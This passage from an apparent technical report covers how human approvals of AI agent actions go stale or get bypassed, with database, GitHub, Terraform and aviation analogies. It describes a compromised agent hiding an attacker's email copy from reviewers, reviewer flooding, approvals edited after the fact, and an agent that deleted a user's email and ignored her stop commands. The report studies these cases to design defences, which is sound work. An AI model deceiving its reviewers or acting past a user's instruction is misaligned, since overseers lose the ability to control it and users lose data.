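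Optimistic methods work well when conflicts are rare. *Concurrency Control in Database Systems* (2018), a summary of early research, points out that they become less efficient for long transactions, because more transactions finish while they run and any of these may conflict. A 21-minute human review is extremely long by database standards. Validation still prevents the wrong deletion, but it doesn't make the approval more likely to succeed.

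A database can record everything a transaction reads, so it can determine which changes conflict. Software can also record what an agent reads, but a reviewer may rely on something they remember or heard in a meeting. A validation step cannot check that information unless the reviewer writes it down.

The claim step in the pseudocode is an example of compare-and-swap, an operation built into most processors. A program supplies an expected value and a new value for a location in memory. The processor writes the new value only if the location still holds the expected one, and no other write to that location can occur between the comparison and the write.

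Compare-and-swap can't detect a value that has changed and changed back. If the billing report had used a table only from 10:12 to 10:19, a check that the table is unused would pass at 10:21. Checking a version number that increases with every change would catch the earlier use and stop the deletion. The better check depends on the action. A table that is empty and unused again may be safe to delete, but a payment account that somebody changed for seven minutes should be reviewed again.

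Websites can offer a similar operation through conditional requests. When a program reads a record, the server sends a tag that identifies the record's current version. The program can later return the tag with a request to change or delete the record. If the record has changed since it was read, the server refuses with the standard error "412 Precondition Failed". This lets an agent act safely on a system it can't lock, provided the server supports the feature and the tag covers the facts that matter.

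### Code reviews and infrastructure plans

Programmers already use bound approvals, which apply only to the exact changes reviewed. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that the code-hosting service records the exact set of proposed changes when someone approves a pull request. If a project turns on the relevant setting, any later change to that set cancels the approval, and nobody can merge the pull request until someone approves it again. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends the setting because otherwise an attacker could add dangerous code just before the merge.

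GitHub used to combine approvals from separate pull requests if they proposed the same version of the code for the same destination, so someone could merge code even though no single request had enough approvals. In *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), GitHub announced that an approval would count only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave it.

A pull request can also become unsafe because the rest of the program has changed. GitHub lets projects deal with this mainly through automated tests. Under its "strict" setting, a pull request must include the latest version of the shared code before anyone can merge it, which means running the tests more often. Under the "loose" setting, the tests may have run on older code, and the project may discover incompatible changes only after the merge. A third option, the merge queue, tests each pull request together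 with the latest code and the requests ahead of it. A person can then approve the change once, while software retests the combination as often as necessary. The same approach would suit many agent actions, wherever software can test the facts that change fastest.

Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for setting up servers and other infrastructure, also includes the surrounding state in the approval. It compares a written description of the desired infrastructure with its record of what exists, then produces a plan of changes. According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, a saved plan contains the proposed changes, the configuration, the software versions and the earlier state. When someone applies the plan, Terraform makes only the listed changes, without asking for another confirmation.

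Terraform's state record has a serial number that increases whenever its contents change, and the plan stores the number it was based on. A reply in kansberry's forum thread, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains that Terraform refuses to apply the plan unless this number matches the latest one. Terraform also compares an identifier for the whole series of records, so a plan for one system can't be applied to another. According to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*, the company's hosted service automatically discards a saved plan if the state changes before someone confirms it, and may discard one left unconfirmed for a few weeks.

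### Checking the result as well as the request

A bound command can still have effects that nobody approved. Databases often contain triggers, rules that make further changes automatically when a table changes. EffectMatch, the system presented in *Beyond Approved Actions*, therefore binds the approval to the expected result and compares it with what the action actually does. Its main example is an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid:

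1. The company's software records the approved result, which is that the status of invoice 4711 changes from "pending" to "paid" and nothing else changes.
2. EffectMatch ties this approval to the current state of the task, the version of the plan, an expiry time and one attempt. It claims the attempt, so a retry or another program can't use the same approval.
3. It runs the update in a private transaction that the database can still undo.
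4. It collects all the changes, including any that triggers made.
5. It compares these changes with the approved result.
6. If they match, it checks the conditions once more and makes the changes permanent. If they don't, it undoes them.

In the example, a trigger also inserts a notification. The database reports that the update succeeded, but EffectMatch finds two changes and the approval covers only one, so it undoes both and the invoice stays "pending". EffectMatch also stores the refusal so that another program that starts later doesn't continue with the accounts because the update appeared to succeed.

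The comparison has three possible outcomes. The outcome is exact when the software has seen all the actual changes and they match the approved ones, diverged when it has seen them all and they differ, and indeterminate when it can't establish that it has seen them all. For instance, an agent may send a payment to a bank and lose the connection before the reply arrives. Assuming the payment failed could lead to a second payment, and assuming it succeeded could mark an unpaid invoice as paid. EffectMatch records the outcome as indeterminate and stops the work that depends on it.

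EffectMatch can inspect changes to a database before they become permanent, but many outside services don't allow this. For those services, EffectMatch can restrict the request beforehand and check the result afterwards, but it can't undo an unwanted effect.

### How EffectMatch performed

The largest test used 206 public tasks from shopping, customer support and travel. The researchers ran each task three times normally, three times with a missing change and three times with a duplicated change. The table compares EffectMatch with running the task directly and with a common safeguard that discards the result if a tool reports an error.

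| Result in 618 runs | Direct | Discard on error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal runs saved correctly | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Wrong results saved, missing change | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Wrong results saved, duplicated change | 138 | 138 | 0 |

The common safeguard was worse both at accepting correct results and at rejecting wrong ones. It discarded 21 correct results because the agent had encountered an error, even though the agent had recovered, and it accepted many wrong results because no tool had reported a problem.

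However, the researchers took the approved results for these 206 tasks from earlier successful runs. EffectMatch already had the right answer to compare with, so the test doesn't show that anyone could have written that answer in advance. In a smaller test of 12 tasks, the researchers derived each approved result from the request, the initial data and the business rules before running the task. In one task, a customer wanted to cancel the part of an order that had not yet shipped. The approved result was to cancel a phone case, refund 35 and leave the delivered phone alone. A refund of 36 counted as a mismatch.

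They then introduced four kinds of fault into each of the 12 tasks, giving 48 combinations. Nine were harmless because repeating the change left the data correct. They ran each of the other 39 three times, and EffectMatch rejected all 117 runs. It also accepted all 36 normal runs. The common safeguard accepted all 117 wrong results.

The researchers also tested EffectMatch with parts removed. Without the final comparison, it saved all 117 wrong results. Without the one-use rule, a repeated request took effect again in all 20 trials. When they removed the link to a particular attempt and its starting state, it accepted 45 approvals that belonged to a different attempt, although the business results were correct. Binding is therefore still needed alongside the comparison of results, since an action can have exactly the approved effect even though nobody approved that attempt.

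Reading requests more carefully can't reveal a difference that appears only after the action has run. In another comparison, the two requests in each of 38 pairs were identical, but one action in each pair had a hidden extra effect. An AI reviewer that saw only the requests allowed 8 of the harmless actions and therefore 8 of the harmful ones. A more permissive reviewer would allow more of both.

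These results are strong for the faults tested, but the researchers chose those faults, and most involved wrong results rather than changes during a long wait. EffectMatch also rejected the outdated approvals and changed plans in a separate set of 80 cases. In practice, it could catch a change only if the change affected a fact that the approval covered. For example, if the recorded state leaves out whether the company has blocked a vendor, a payment to a blocked vendor still matches the approved effect and goes ahead.

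The main drawback is the work of specifying results. On the public tasks, the software added about a thousandth of a second, but someone had to write rules that determined the right refund, payment method and order status. This is feasible for routine business operations but would be much harder for a coding agent asked to repair a program, because nobody knows the exact result before the work is done.

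### Whether the reviewer approved the real action

EffectMatch assumes that the approved result is what the approver wanted. Kodathala and colleagues examine the step before that, where a dishonest agent may get an action approved by describing a different one. They propose that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that runs.

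The second condition comes from European payment rules. When someone makes an online payment, the authentication code must be linked to the amount and the payee, and the payer must see both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. A thief who intercepts a code for a €50 payment to a bookshop therefore can't use it to send €5,000 somewhere else, as they could if the code only proved the payer's identity.

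For agents, the same idea requires trusted software between the agent and its tools. In the researchers' design, the agent sends a proposed action to a separate computer, which stores it and calculates its digest. The computer creates the approval screen from the stored action, not from the agent's description. The reviewer's phone signs the digest together with a number specific to that request, and the computer then runs the stored action once. If the agent later submits different arguments, the computer refuses them.

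One test shows why the source of the information on a reviewer's screen matters. A user asks a compromised agent to email a report to their boss. The agent adds a hidden copy to an attacker's address but describes only the email to the boss. Fifteen language models acting as reviewers all approved the request when they saw the agent's description, and all refused when they saw a screen that listed every recipient.

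Across 23 attacks, the models refused 30% when they relied on the agent's description and 98% when they had the trusted screen. They also refused 16% of harmless requests with the trusted screen and none without it. Most of those refusals seem to come from a flaw in the test, because the messages contained placeholder text such as "report placeholder", which the models objected to. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

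The researchers also replayed 609 attacks with simulated human reviewers. When the agent lied about its action, the attack succeeded in 54% of cases if reviewers saw the agent's description, and in 3% if they saw the trusted screen and compared it with the task. The trusted screen made no difference for reviewers who believed the agent's explanation wherever it appeared, because the screen still included that explanation in a marked box. Removing the box reduced the attack success rate to 5%.

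No people took part, so these figures depend on assumptions about how people behave. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command they could see, which suggests that people would catch far fewer attacks than the 98% the models refused. Flooding also remained a problem even with limits on the number of requests, as an attacker who kept asking succeeded against a simulated reviewer in 45% to 60% of trials.

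Reviewing on a separate phone made no measurable difference compared with using a trusted screen on the agent's own computer. A separate device should help when an attacker controls that screen, but none of the experiments tested this. The binding is more dependable because it works regardless of how carefully the reviewer reads.

### What happens when a paused agent resumes

Many developers build agents with toolkits that can save a paused run and continue it later. This avoids keeping a computer busy while a person decides and allows very long delays. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* describes waits of hours, days or an indefinite period, and Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* mentions months or years. Saving the run preserves the agent's work, but the agent's information about the world becomes older during the wait.

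Temporal's example uses the request "Delete all test data from the production database". The agent proposes an action and waits, and the software accepts an answer only if its number matches the pending request, so an answer to one request can't approve another. After approval, the example runs the action without checking the database again. The sample program only prints a message, but a developer who replaced that with a real deletion would have the same gap as in the case of the 40 tables.

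Cloudflare's example checks an expense claim, waits up to seven days for a manager to answer, and then processes the data from before the wait. The check only confirms that the amount is greater than zero, which will still be true a week later. But if a developer also checked the remaining budget before the wait, the money might be gone by the time the manager answered.

Another of Cloudflare's methods is riskier in this respect. When an agent's program resumes after an approval, it starts again from the beginning, and the software supplies the stored results of the steps it had already completed. This prevents the program from repeating actions such as sending an email. But if one of those steps was looking up a price or an account balance, the program receives the old answer. Developers therefore have to treat lookups differently from actions, because lookups often need to run again.

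OpenAI's Agents SDK can also save a paused run in a file or database. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* advises developers who expect long waits to store a version number for their code, so that the right version resumes the run. It has no similar advice about the data that the agent relied on. The SDK also lets a reviewer approve every use of a tool for the rest of the run, and this permission is saved with the run. If a reviewer approves all deletions on Monday with 40 particular tables in mind, the agent might resume on Thursday and delete other tables without asking.

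Kodathala and colleagues audited ten toolkits to check whether the action that ran was the one approved. They could test this for eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, including the OpenAI toolkit's. One passed partly, because it blocked changes made while resuming the run but not changes to the stored session. The other four, in LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and CrewAI, let someone change the action after approval, for instance by editing the saved history.

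Five toolkits, including OpenAI's, normally used each approval only once, but if someone restored an earlier saved copy of the run and resumed it, the action ran again. The record that an approval has been used should therefore be stored outside the run, where restoring the run can't erase it.

The audit covered each toolkit's standard approval mechanism, and a careful developer can add the missing protections. It didn't test what happens when the data changes during the pause. The documentation's examples suggest that the developer would usually have to write a check for such changes too, because a general toolkit can't determine which facts matter to a particular action.

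### Choosing which facts to include

The hardest part of tying an approval to what was reviewed is deciding which changes should cancel it. If the record of the reviewed action and state covers too little, wrong actions go ahead, but if it covers too much, harmless changes cancel almost every approval.

Terraform's serial number belongs to its own record of the infrastructure, so if someone changes a server by hand, the number stays the same until Terraform updates the record. A saved plan can therefore pass the check even though the server has changed. Terraform can also reject a plan when nothing meaningful has changed, for example after someone has added an existing server to the record, according to a reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan*.

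GitHub users have met the second problem too. Bazarova's *Why are my reviews being dismissed in my Pipeline?* describes teams that approve several pull requests, merge one and find that GitHub has cancelled the approvals of all the others. The merge alters the common starting point that GitHub uses to calculate the changes, even though the contents of the other pull requests are the same. Graphite's *dismiss-stale-approvals* tool instead cancels an approval only if the proposed changes themselves are different.

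To see how much the choice matters, suppose a request to delete the 40 tables takes 4 minutes, with 6 relevant changes an hour, as before. Nine tenths of those changes are programs starting to use a table. The rest of the database also changes harmlessly about once a minute.

| What the approval covers | Outdated action goes ahead | Valid approval cancelled | Valid approval used |
|---|---|---|---|
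| Only the command | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| The command and the use of the 40 tables | 3% | 0% | 67% |
| The command and the version of the whole database | 0% | 66% | 1% |

In the remaining cases, the software correctly cancels an outdated approval. Tying approvals to the whole database removes the last 3% of errors but also cancels almost every valid approval. The middle option is much better here because one kind of fact accounts for most of the risk.

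Recording a condition instead of a value often helps. An approval to buy a ticket "at $500" becomes invalid if the price falls to $490, but an approval to buy it "for at most $600" stays valid. Similarly, approval of a payment can depend on the vendor not being blocked, so a new telephone number in the vendor's record doesn't invalidate it. Terraform has narrowed its reports in a similar way. According to IBM, older versions listed every change made outside Terraform, while newer ones list only those directly related to the proposed changes.

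Someone also has to choose the conditions. The agent can suggest some, because software can record what the agent read before making the request, as Liu, Fang and Qian's Concord does with lines in a file. But an agent that has overlooked the year-end accounts will leave them out of both the conditions and the summary. For common actions such as payments and deletions, a standard list written by the people responsible for the system is probably better. Reviewers can then add a condition when they rely on something unusual.

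A rough rule for a single fact is to compare the cost of ignoring it with the cost of checking it. Let r be the rate of changes that would make the action wrong, h the harm if it went ahead, f the rate of harmless changes that would cancel the approval, and k the cost of asking again. For short waits, the fact is worth including if

r × h > f × k

Suppose a company blocks a given vendor once in 1,000 days on average, and a payment to a blocked vendor costs it $5,000. If an approval stays valid when the vendor's record changes, the company loses an average of $5 for each day the approval waits. If the record changes harmlessly once in 100 days and a new approval takes $10 of staff time, voiding the approval whenever the record changes adds only 10 cents a day. Voiding it whenever anything changes in the company's whole list of vendors, which might happen 50 times a day, would cost $500 a day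 for the same protection.

The true value of k is higher than the staff time, because each unnecessary request also lengthens the queue and adds to approval fatigue.

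## What an agent should do when an approval is old or missing

When the approval check fails at the time of use, the software blocks the action and the agent's task remains unfinished. The agent can abandon the action, ask again, do a smaller part that is easy to undo, or use a fallback that its designers chose in advance. The best response depends mainly on how much harm waiting would do and how hard the action is to undo.

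| Situation | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reason for the action has gone | Abandon it | Someone else has already paid the invoice |
| Waiting does little harm, and the action is hard to undo | Ask again, showing only what changed | One of 40 tables due for deletion has come into use |
| Waiting is costly, and part of the action is easy to undo | Do that part and ask about the rest | A shop's agent hides a faulty product from the website but asks before cancelling orders |
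| Waiting soon does serious harm | Use the fallback | A disk is nearly full, so the agent adds storage instead of deleting data |

In each case the agent has to stop before it acts. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents know when not to act, doesn't count an agent as abstaining if it acts and adds a warning afterwards.

Before asking again, the agent may be able to settle the matter itself. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) allows it a limited check, such as looking up a state again, as long as the check doesn't give it any new powers. If that fails, the agent should ask for exactly what is missing and restate the action it will take. It should show the whole request unless the reviewer read the full version a few minutes ago, in which case showing only the change is enough.

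An agent may need separate permission for a less drastic action than the one a reviewer approved. Renaming a table is easier to undo than deleting it, but approval to delete the table doesn't cover renaming it. A program that still needs the table would also fail to find it under its old name.

A fallback can still involve action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) presents a design for an agent that has 60 seconds to advise a nurse how urgently a patient needs care. The design biases the agent towards rating patients as more urgent, because leaving a critically ill person in the waiting room is much worse than overestimating a patient's urgency. In another of the paper's examples, an agent has five minutes to deal with each fault in a telephone network. It may repair minor faults by itself but must pass serious ones to a person, so a short deadline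 alone doesn't justify acting without permission.

### When asking again doesn't end

Asking again takes time, and something else may change before the next answer. By the staleness formula, an attempt that takes a time T from snapshot to action succeeds with probability e^(−cT), where c is now the rate of changes that cancel an approval. If every attempt starts from a new snapshot, the average number of attempts is 1 divided by that probability:

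e^(cT)

If there are 6 changes an hour and each attempt takes 20 minutes, cT is 2 and a task takes about 7 attempts on average, or two and a half hours. After 7 attempts, 36% of tasks are unfinished, and after 20 attempts, 5% are. If each attempt takes 30 minutes instead, the average rises to 20 attempts.

The formula assumes that the reviewer always approves, that c stays constant, and that every attempt takes equally long. If half of the attempts, at random, take 10 minutes and the rest take 30, the average falls to about 5 attempts, because a 10-minute attempt soon occurs. But if some requests are always slow, perhaps because they are hard to read, the average over all requests rises to about 11.

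The formula also assumes that the software detects a change only at the end of an attempt, but in *Faramesh*, new information can settle a waiting action before anyone answers. If the software cancels a request as soon as something changes and immediately sends another, the average total time becomes (e^(cT) − 1)/c. In the 20-minute example, that is 64 minutes instead of 148, though the agent still sends about 7 requests.

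Repeated requests also lengthen the queue. The reviewer in the earlier example could handle 20 requests an hour but produced at most about 7 valid approvals an hour. If agents start more than about 7 new tasks an hour and ask again after every stale approval, the queue grows without limit, even if they start fewer than 20.

A limit on attempts prevents this. *What happens when nobody approves the agent* (2026) describes a sample finance assistant whose software limits how many rounds of approval the model can start. However, if cT is 2 and the limit is three attempts, only 35% of tasks succeed, and the agent has to abandon the others or hand them to a person. The handover should include what the agent tried, which condition failed and what the person needs to decide.

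If one kind of request often reaches the limit, its design probably needs to change. One option is to show the reviewer only what has changed, which can shorten T. If the reviewer is still at the screen and answers within a minute, the average falls to 1.1 attempts. The other option is to reduce c by letting the approval remain valid through more changes.

### Approving a range instead of a single state

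A conditional approval covers every state that meets its preconditions, such as "buy the ticket if the price is at most $600". Suppose the price changes 6 times an hour and approval takes 20 minutes. An agent that requests approval for one exact price needs about 7 attempts to get an approval that is still valid when it arrives. If only one change in ten takes the price above $600, an agent that requests the conditional approval needs about 1.2 attempts.

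A conditional approval requires the reviewer to foresee which changes matter. If the only condition is the price, the agent will buy the $550 ticket even if it is no longer refundable or the airline has moved the flight to the day after the meeting.

An approval is safer if it allows a range only for facts that often change harmlessly. For example, approval to buy a plane ticket could allow any price up to $600 but require the same flight, date and refund terms. Software must also be able to check each condition, because a condition like "if the seller still seems trustworthy" leaves the decision with the agent.

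A standing rule, which approves many future actions at once, requires even more foresight. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that with such rules, people exercise judgement when they grant the rule rather than when each action happens. It recommends limiting each rule to a specific command, a certain form of arguments or one resource, and making the rule revocable. Riskier actions should need fresh confirmation at intervals or not qualify for a standing rule at all.

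Microsoft's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflows*, a tutorial for developers, shows how easily a rule can cover too much. Its sample code automatically approves amounts under $1,000 during business hours, but it checks only the hour of the day, so it also approves them at weekends and until 5:59 p.m. If a request doesn't include an amount, the code treats the amount as zero and approves it. The sample also doesn't limit the number of approvals, so an agent could make a hundred transfers of $999. A developer who noticed these problems could correct them all.

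### How a flight clearance expires

Aviation has an official procedure for permissions that expire. Under instrument flight rules (IFR), air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart even when the pilots can't see each other. At an airport without a control tower, a pilot may get an IFR clearance that becomes void if the aircraft hasn't taken off by a specified time.

In a typical example from Flying's *Is Busting a Void Time A BIG Deal?*, the controller gives the time as 16:20 and says the clearance is void if the aircraft hasn't taken off by 16:30. A pilot who hasn't left by then must report their intentions by 16:40.

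When a void time passes, the pilot loses the authority to depart under instrument flight rules until a controller issues a new release. The clearance and flight plan remain in place, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026). The pilot therefore doesn't have to start over, much as an agent can ask about one changed table without repeating the whole request.

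The pilot must also contact air traffic control as soon as possible. The FAA's *Section 2. Departure Procedures* allows at most 30 minutes after the void time. If the pilot has not made contact by then, air traffic control treats the aircraft as overdue and begins search and rescue.

These rules exist because the controller has to keep other aircraft out of the way. Without radar or a report from the pilot, the controller can't tell whether the aircraft is still on the ground or already in the clouds. The FAA's *Chapter 10. Emergencies* requires controllers to restrict or suspend, for 30 minutes after the void time, other IFR traffic that an overdue aircraft could affect, unless they use radar to keep aircraft apart. A pilot who forgets to call can therefore delay other flights.

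The void time works partly because the controller keeps space free until then. An expiry time on an agent's approval doesn't reserve anything by itself, so a lock that expires is a closer equivalent. Even in aviation the protection is incomplete, since the FAA defines a takeoff clearance as based on *known* traffic.

The FAA's *Chapter 4. IFR* requires a controller who gives a void time to state the current time as well, unless the limit is a number of minutes. Without the current time, a pilot whose watch is slow could leave too late. Computers whose clocks disagree can make the same mistake with an expiry time.

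The designer also has to specify what an agent should do if its approval expires after it has begun to act. The glossary's international definition keeps a clearance valid if the aircraft has already taken action to comply with it, while the American rule requires the aircraft to be in the air. An agent that has deleted 20 of its 40 tables could finish, stop or undo the deletions.

### When nobody answers

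A timeout rule determines what the agent does if the reviewer doesn't respond. The agent can treat silence as a refusal, go ahead, or pass the question to someone else.

Official guidance mostly favours denying an action that hasn't been approved. The example software in Microsoft's *Approval Workflows* waits 300 seconds and then denies the action, because an unanswered request shouldn't count as approval. Microsoft's other tutorial applies the same rule when the approval program fails or nobody has set one up. Cloudflare suggests rejecting the request or passing it on.

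One reason to refuse an action when no reviewer responds is that silence doesn't show whether the reviewer would approve it. The reviewer may be asleep, or may never have received the request. Refusing also means an attacker gains nothing by sending a dangerous request at three in the morning, when nobody is likely to answer.

But a short time limit can block a lot of useful work. If approvals take as long as the gaps before users' next messages in Zhu and colleagues' sessions, a 5-minute limit would reject roughly 10% to 50% of requests. An attacker could also block legitimate work by flooding the reviewer with requests until the legitimate ones expire. The agent should still check approvals that arrive within the limit when it uses them, because they can be out of date too.

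Software should record a timeout separately from a person's refusal, because the agent can reasonably ask again after a timeout, when someone is available, but asking again after a refusal pressures the reviewer to change their decision. In the sample finance assistant, one denial stays in force for the rest of the user's current prompt.

Refusing an action when no one responds also works only for actions that the software sends to a person for approval. The sample policy in *Approval Workflows* lets an agent take any action that no rule mentions, so the agent can write files without asking, and the timeout never applies to those writes.

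If an agent goes ahead after a timeout, its action no longer needs approval and happens unless someone rejects it in time. Microsoft's toolkit permits this but describes it as rare, on the grounds that an unimportant action wouldn't need approval. That reasoning holds for payments and deletions, but agents also ask people about small ambiguities. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives the example of a customer who has two active orders and mentions cancelling only one. The agent asks a question with a fixed set of answers and a default that applies if nobody responds in time.

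Whether an agent can safely use a default when a person doesn't reply depends on the default. For example, if the agent asks which of a customer's two orders to cancel, leaving both in place can delay the customer, but if it cancels the newer one, it might cancel the wrong one. The question should state the default so that the person knows what will happen if they don't reply.

A simple comparison shows when proceeding makes sense. Let q be the chance that the action is wrong, h the harm if it is, and w the cost of failing to take a correct action in time. Proceeding is better on average if

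q × h < (1 − q) × w

Suppose an agent wants to send a $15 voucher to a customer whose parcel is late. If there is a 10% chance that the customer shouldn't get one, sending it costs $1.50 on average. If leaving a deserving customer without one costs $5 in lost goodwill, refusing costs $4.50 on average, so the agent should send it. For a deletion with a 5% chance of destroying data worth $10,000, proceeding costs $500 on average, while keeping the data for another day may cost only a few cents, so the agent should wait. These averages don't hold when an attacker can choose the action, because the attacker can pick one that is certain to be wrong.

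Passing the question on makes an answer more likely. If each of three people independently has a 70% chance of responding within 5 minutes, the chance that at least one does is 97%. But the third person may answer 15 minutes after the original snapshot, when the chance of a relevant change has reached 78%, so the software should take a new snapshot before it contacts each person. The second and third reviewers may also know less about the task than the first and so need more explanation.

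An agent that escalates a decision still needs a rule for what to do if nobody responds. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as suspending the agent until a higher authority responds, which might never happen. AWS lists workflows without a timeout or an escalation path among common mistakes. It recommends contacting a second reviewer or management, or using a safe fallback, which usually means blocking the action.

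For most agents, the best fallback seems to be refusing to act without a current approval. Escalating to a person is worth the interruption when delay would do serious harm, and going ahead is reasonable for minor actions that are easy to undo.

### The 40 tables

In the database example, the check at 10:21 finds that the billing report is using one of the 40 tables. The agent can wait, because keeping unused tables takes up only a little storage. Abandoning the whole job would waste the reviewer's work on the other 39, and deleting those 39 straight away would go beyond the approval, which covered all 40 as a single action.

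The agent should therefore ask again: "One table came into use at 10:12. Delete the other 39?" The reviewer answered only a minute earlier and may still be at the screen. If the second answer takes another minute, there is about a 9% chance that one of the 39 comes into use in that time.

A conditional approval would have avoided the second request. The reviewer could have approved deleting each listed table only if it was still unused at that moment, and asked the agent to report any it kept. If each table comes into use about once in 400 minutes, the agent would delete 38 of the 40 on average after a 21-minute delay. If the approval instead required all 40 to be still unused, the agent would need about eight attempts to delete them.

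This condition still wouldn't protect tables that feed the year-end accounts, because the program that uses them runs only once a year and they go unused for months. The reviewer would have to add a condition for them, such as written confirmation from the finance department.

A 5-minute timeout would have been a poor choice here because the software would have refused the request at 10:05, 13 minutes before the reviewer left the meeting and opened it. If the software had gone ahead at 10:05 instead, it would have destroyed no billing data, since the report hadn't started yet, but the report would have failed at 10:12 because its table was missing. It would be better to keep the request open until the end of the working day, refresh the list when the reviewer opens it, and refuse the request if nobody answers.

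If the disk were going to fill up within the hour and stop the company from taking orders, the agent should contact a second person immediately. If that person didn't answer either, the agent could add storage, provided someone had authorized that in advance. It could then leave the tables alone until a reviewer was available.

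## Stopping and undoing when the agent does not wait

An agent that needs approval does nothing until someone answers, but an agent with automatic approval carries on until someone stops it. How much it does in the meantime depends on its speed and on how long a person takes to respond. If it completes r actions a minute, the number of actions before it stops is

N = r × (time to notice + time to decide + time to deliver the stop)

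An agent that takes six seconds per action completes 10 actions a minute. If its user takes 60 seconds to notice a problem, 20 seconds to decide what to do and 10 seconds to get a stop command to the agent, the agent completes 15 actions in those 90 seconds.

The table applies the same times to a person who supervises 100 agents.

| Situation | Time until the agents stop | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
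| One agent, and it goes wrong | 90 seconds | 15 |
| One of 100 goes wrong, and the person looks at each in turn for 10 seconds | 530 seconds on average | 88 |
| All 100 go wrong, and one command stops them all | 90 seconds | 1,500 |
| All 100 go wrong, and the person stops them one at a time | 90 seconds to 18 minutes | 9,750 |

All 100 agents can easily go wrong together if they share an instruction or an outdated record. One command that stops every agent then prevents more than 8,000 wrong actions. With a single agent, noticing the problem takes the most time, so an alarm within a second would reduce the 15 actions to about 5.

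The formula counts actions, and one action can affect many things. A single command can move hundreds of emails to the trash.

### How often people interrupt

Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code turn on full automatic approval and interrupt the agent about twice as often as beginners. Few of these interruptions seem to be emergency stops. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason (32%) was to give the agent missing technical context or correct it. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone.

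Many turns are also too short for anyone to interrupt usefully. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a stop that takes 90 seconds would come after the agent had finished. Interruption matters more in the longest turns, and by early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

The data can't show whether users interrupted in time or how many mistakes they missed. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and Claude Code's default at the time made beginners more likely to approve each action. Claude itself classified the reasons for interrupting, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the sessions by hand. Nearly all the sessions involved software, which people can test before releasing, so interruption could work less well for an agent that sends payments.

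### Knight Capital

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of a trading program for about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 and lost more than $460 million. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a marker that had once switched that function on, so orders with the marker started it on the eighth server. The function no longer kept track of how many shares it had already traded, and kept sending orders. It turned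 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, at nearly 1,500 a second.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened, so the firm spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong. Their monitoring screen lagged under the heavy trading and gave inaccurate figures. It also didn't show the limits for each account, so anyone using it had to know them already. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the fault, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

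While the program was still trading, the staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made things worse, because those servers also held the old function and began to use it. Suspecting the newest code was reasonable, but nobody had realized that the eighth server lacked it. More up-to-date trading figures wouldn't have corrected that mistake. The SEC doesn't say when the staff removed the code or how much this added to the loss.

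Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting this one would have cost Knight business, since it normally handled about 1% or more of all trading in listed US shares. But the fault cost an average of about $10 million a minute, so a few minutes spent looking for the cause cost far more than most interruptions to normal business would have.

An automatic limit could have stopped the orders much sooner. The account in which the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to any system that could block them. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. Growing at their average rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

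Outdated data had already cost Knight nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday. Knight fixed that system, but according to the SEC, it had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

### An agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox she could archive or delete. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue says she told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began clearing out her inbox anyway.

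According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction during compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, OpenClaw compacts it by replacing the older part with a summary. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction.

Her screenshots show that she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, but it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes her as telling the agent afterwards that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

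The agent reported that it had moved hundreds of emails to the trash or the archive. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the researcher Kate Crawford, speaking at a technology conference, described this as the deletion of the entire inbox. That seems to be an exaggeration. The agent also told Yue that it remembered her rule and had broken it. This doesn't disprove her explanation, because she had just restated the rule in her question.

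PC Gamer reported another user's claim that the single word "stop" would have aborted the agent's work. Yue had typed longer phrases. The magazine also acknowledged that the episode might not have been real, since the public evidence consists of Yue's posts and screenshots.

OpenClaw's current *Command queue* documentation shows why the wording could matter. An ordinary message doesn't interrupt a tool that is already running. The model normally sees the message once its current tools have finished, but sometimes only after the whole run is over. "/stop" aborts the run. Yue's version may have worked differently, and it isn't clear whether her messages were still waiting or the model had read them and carried on.

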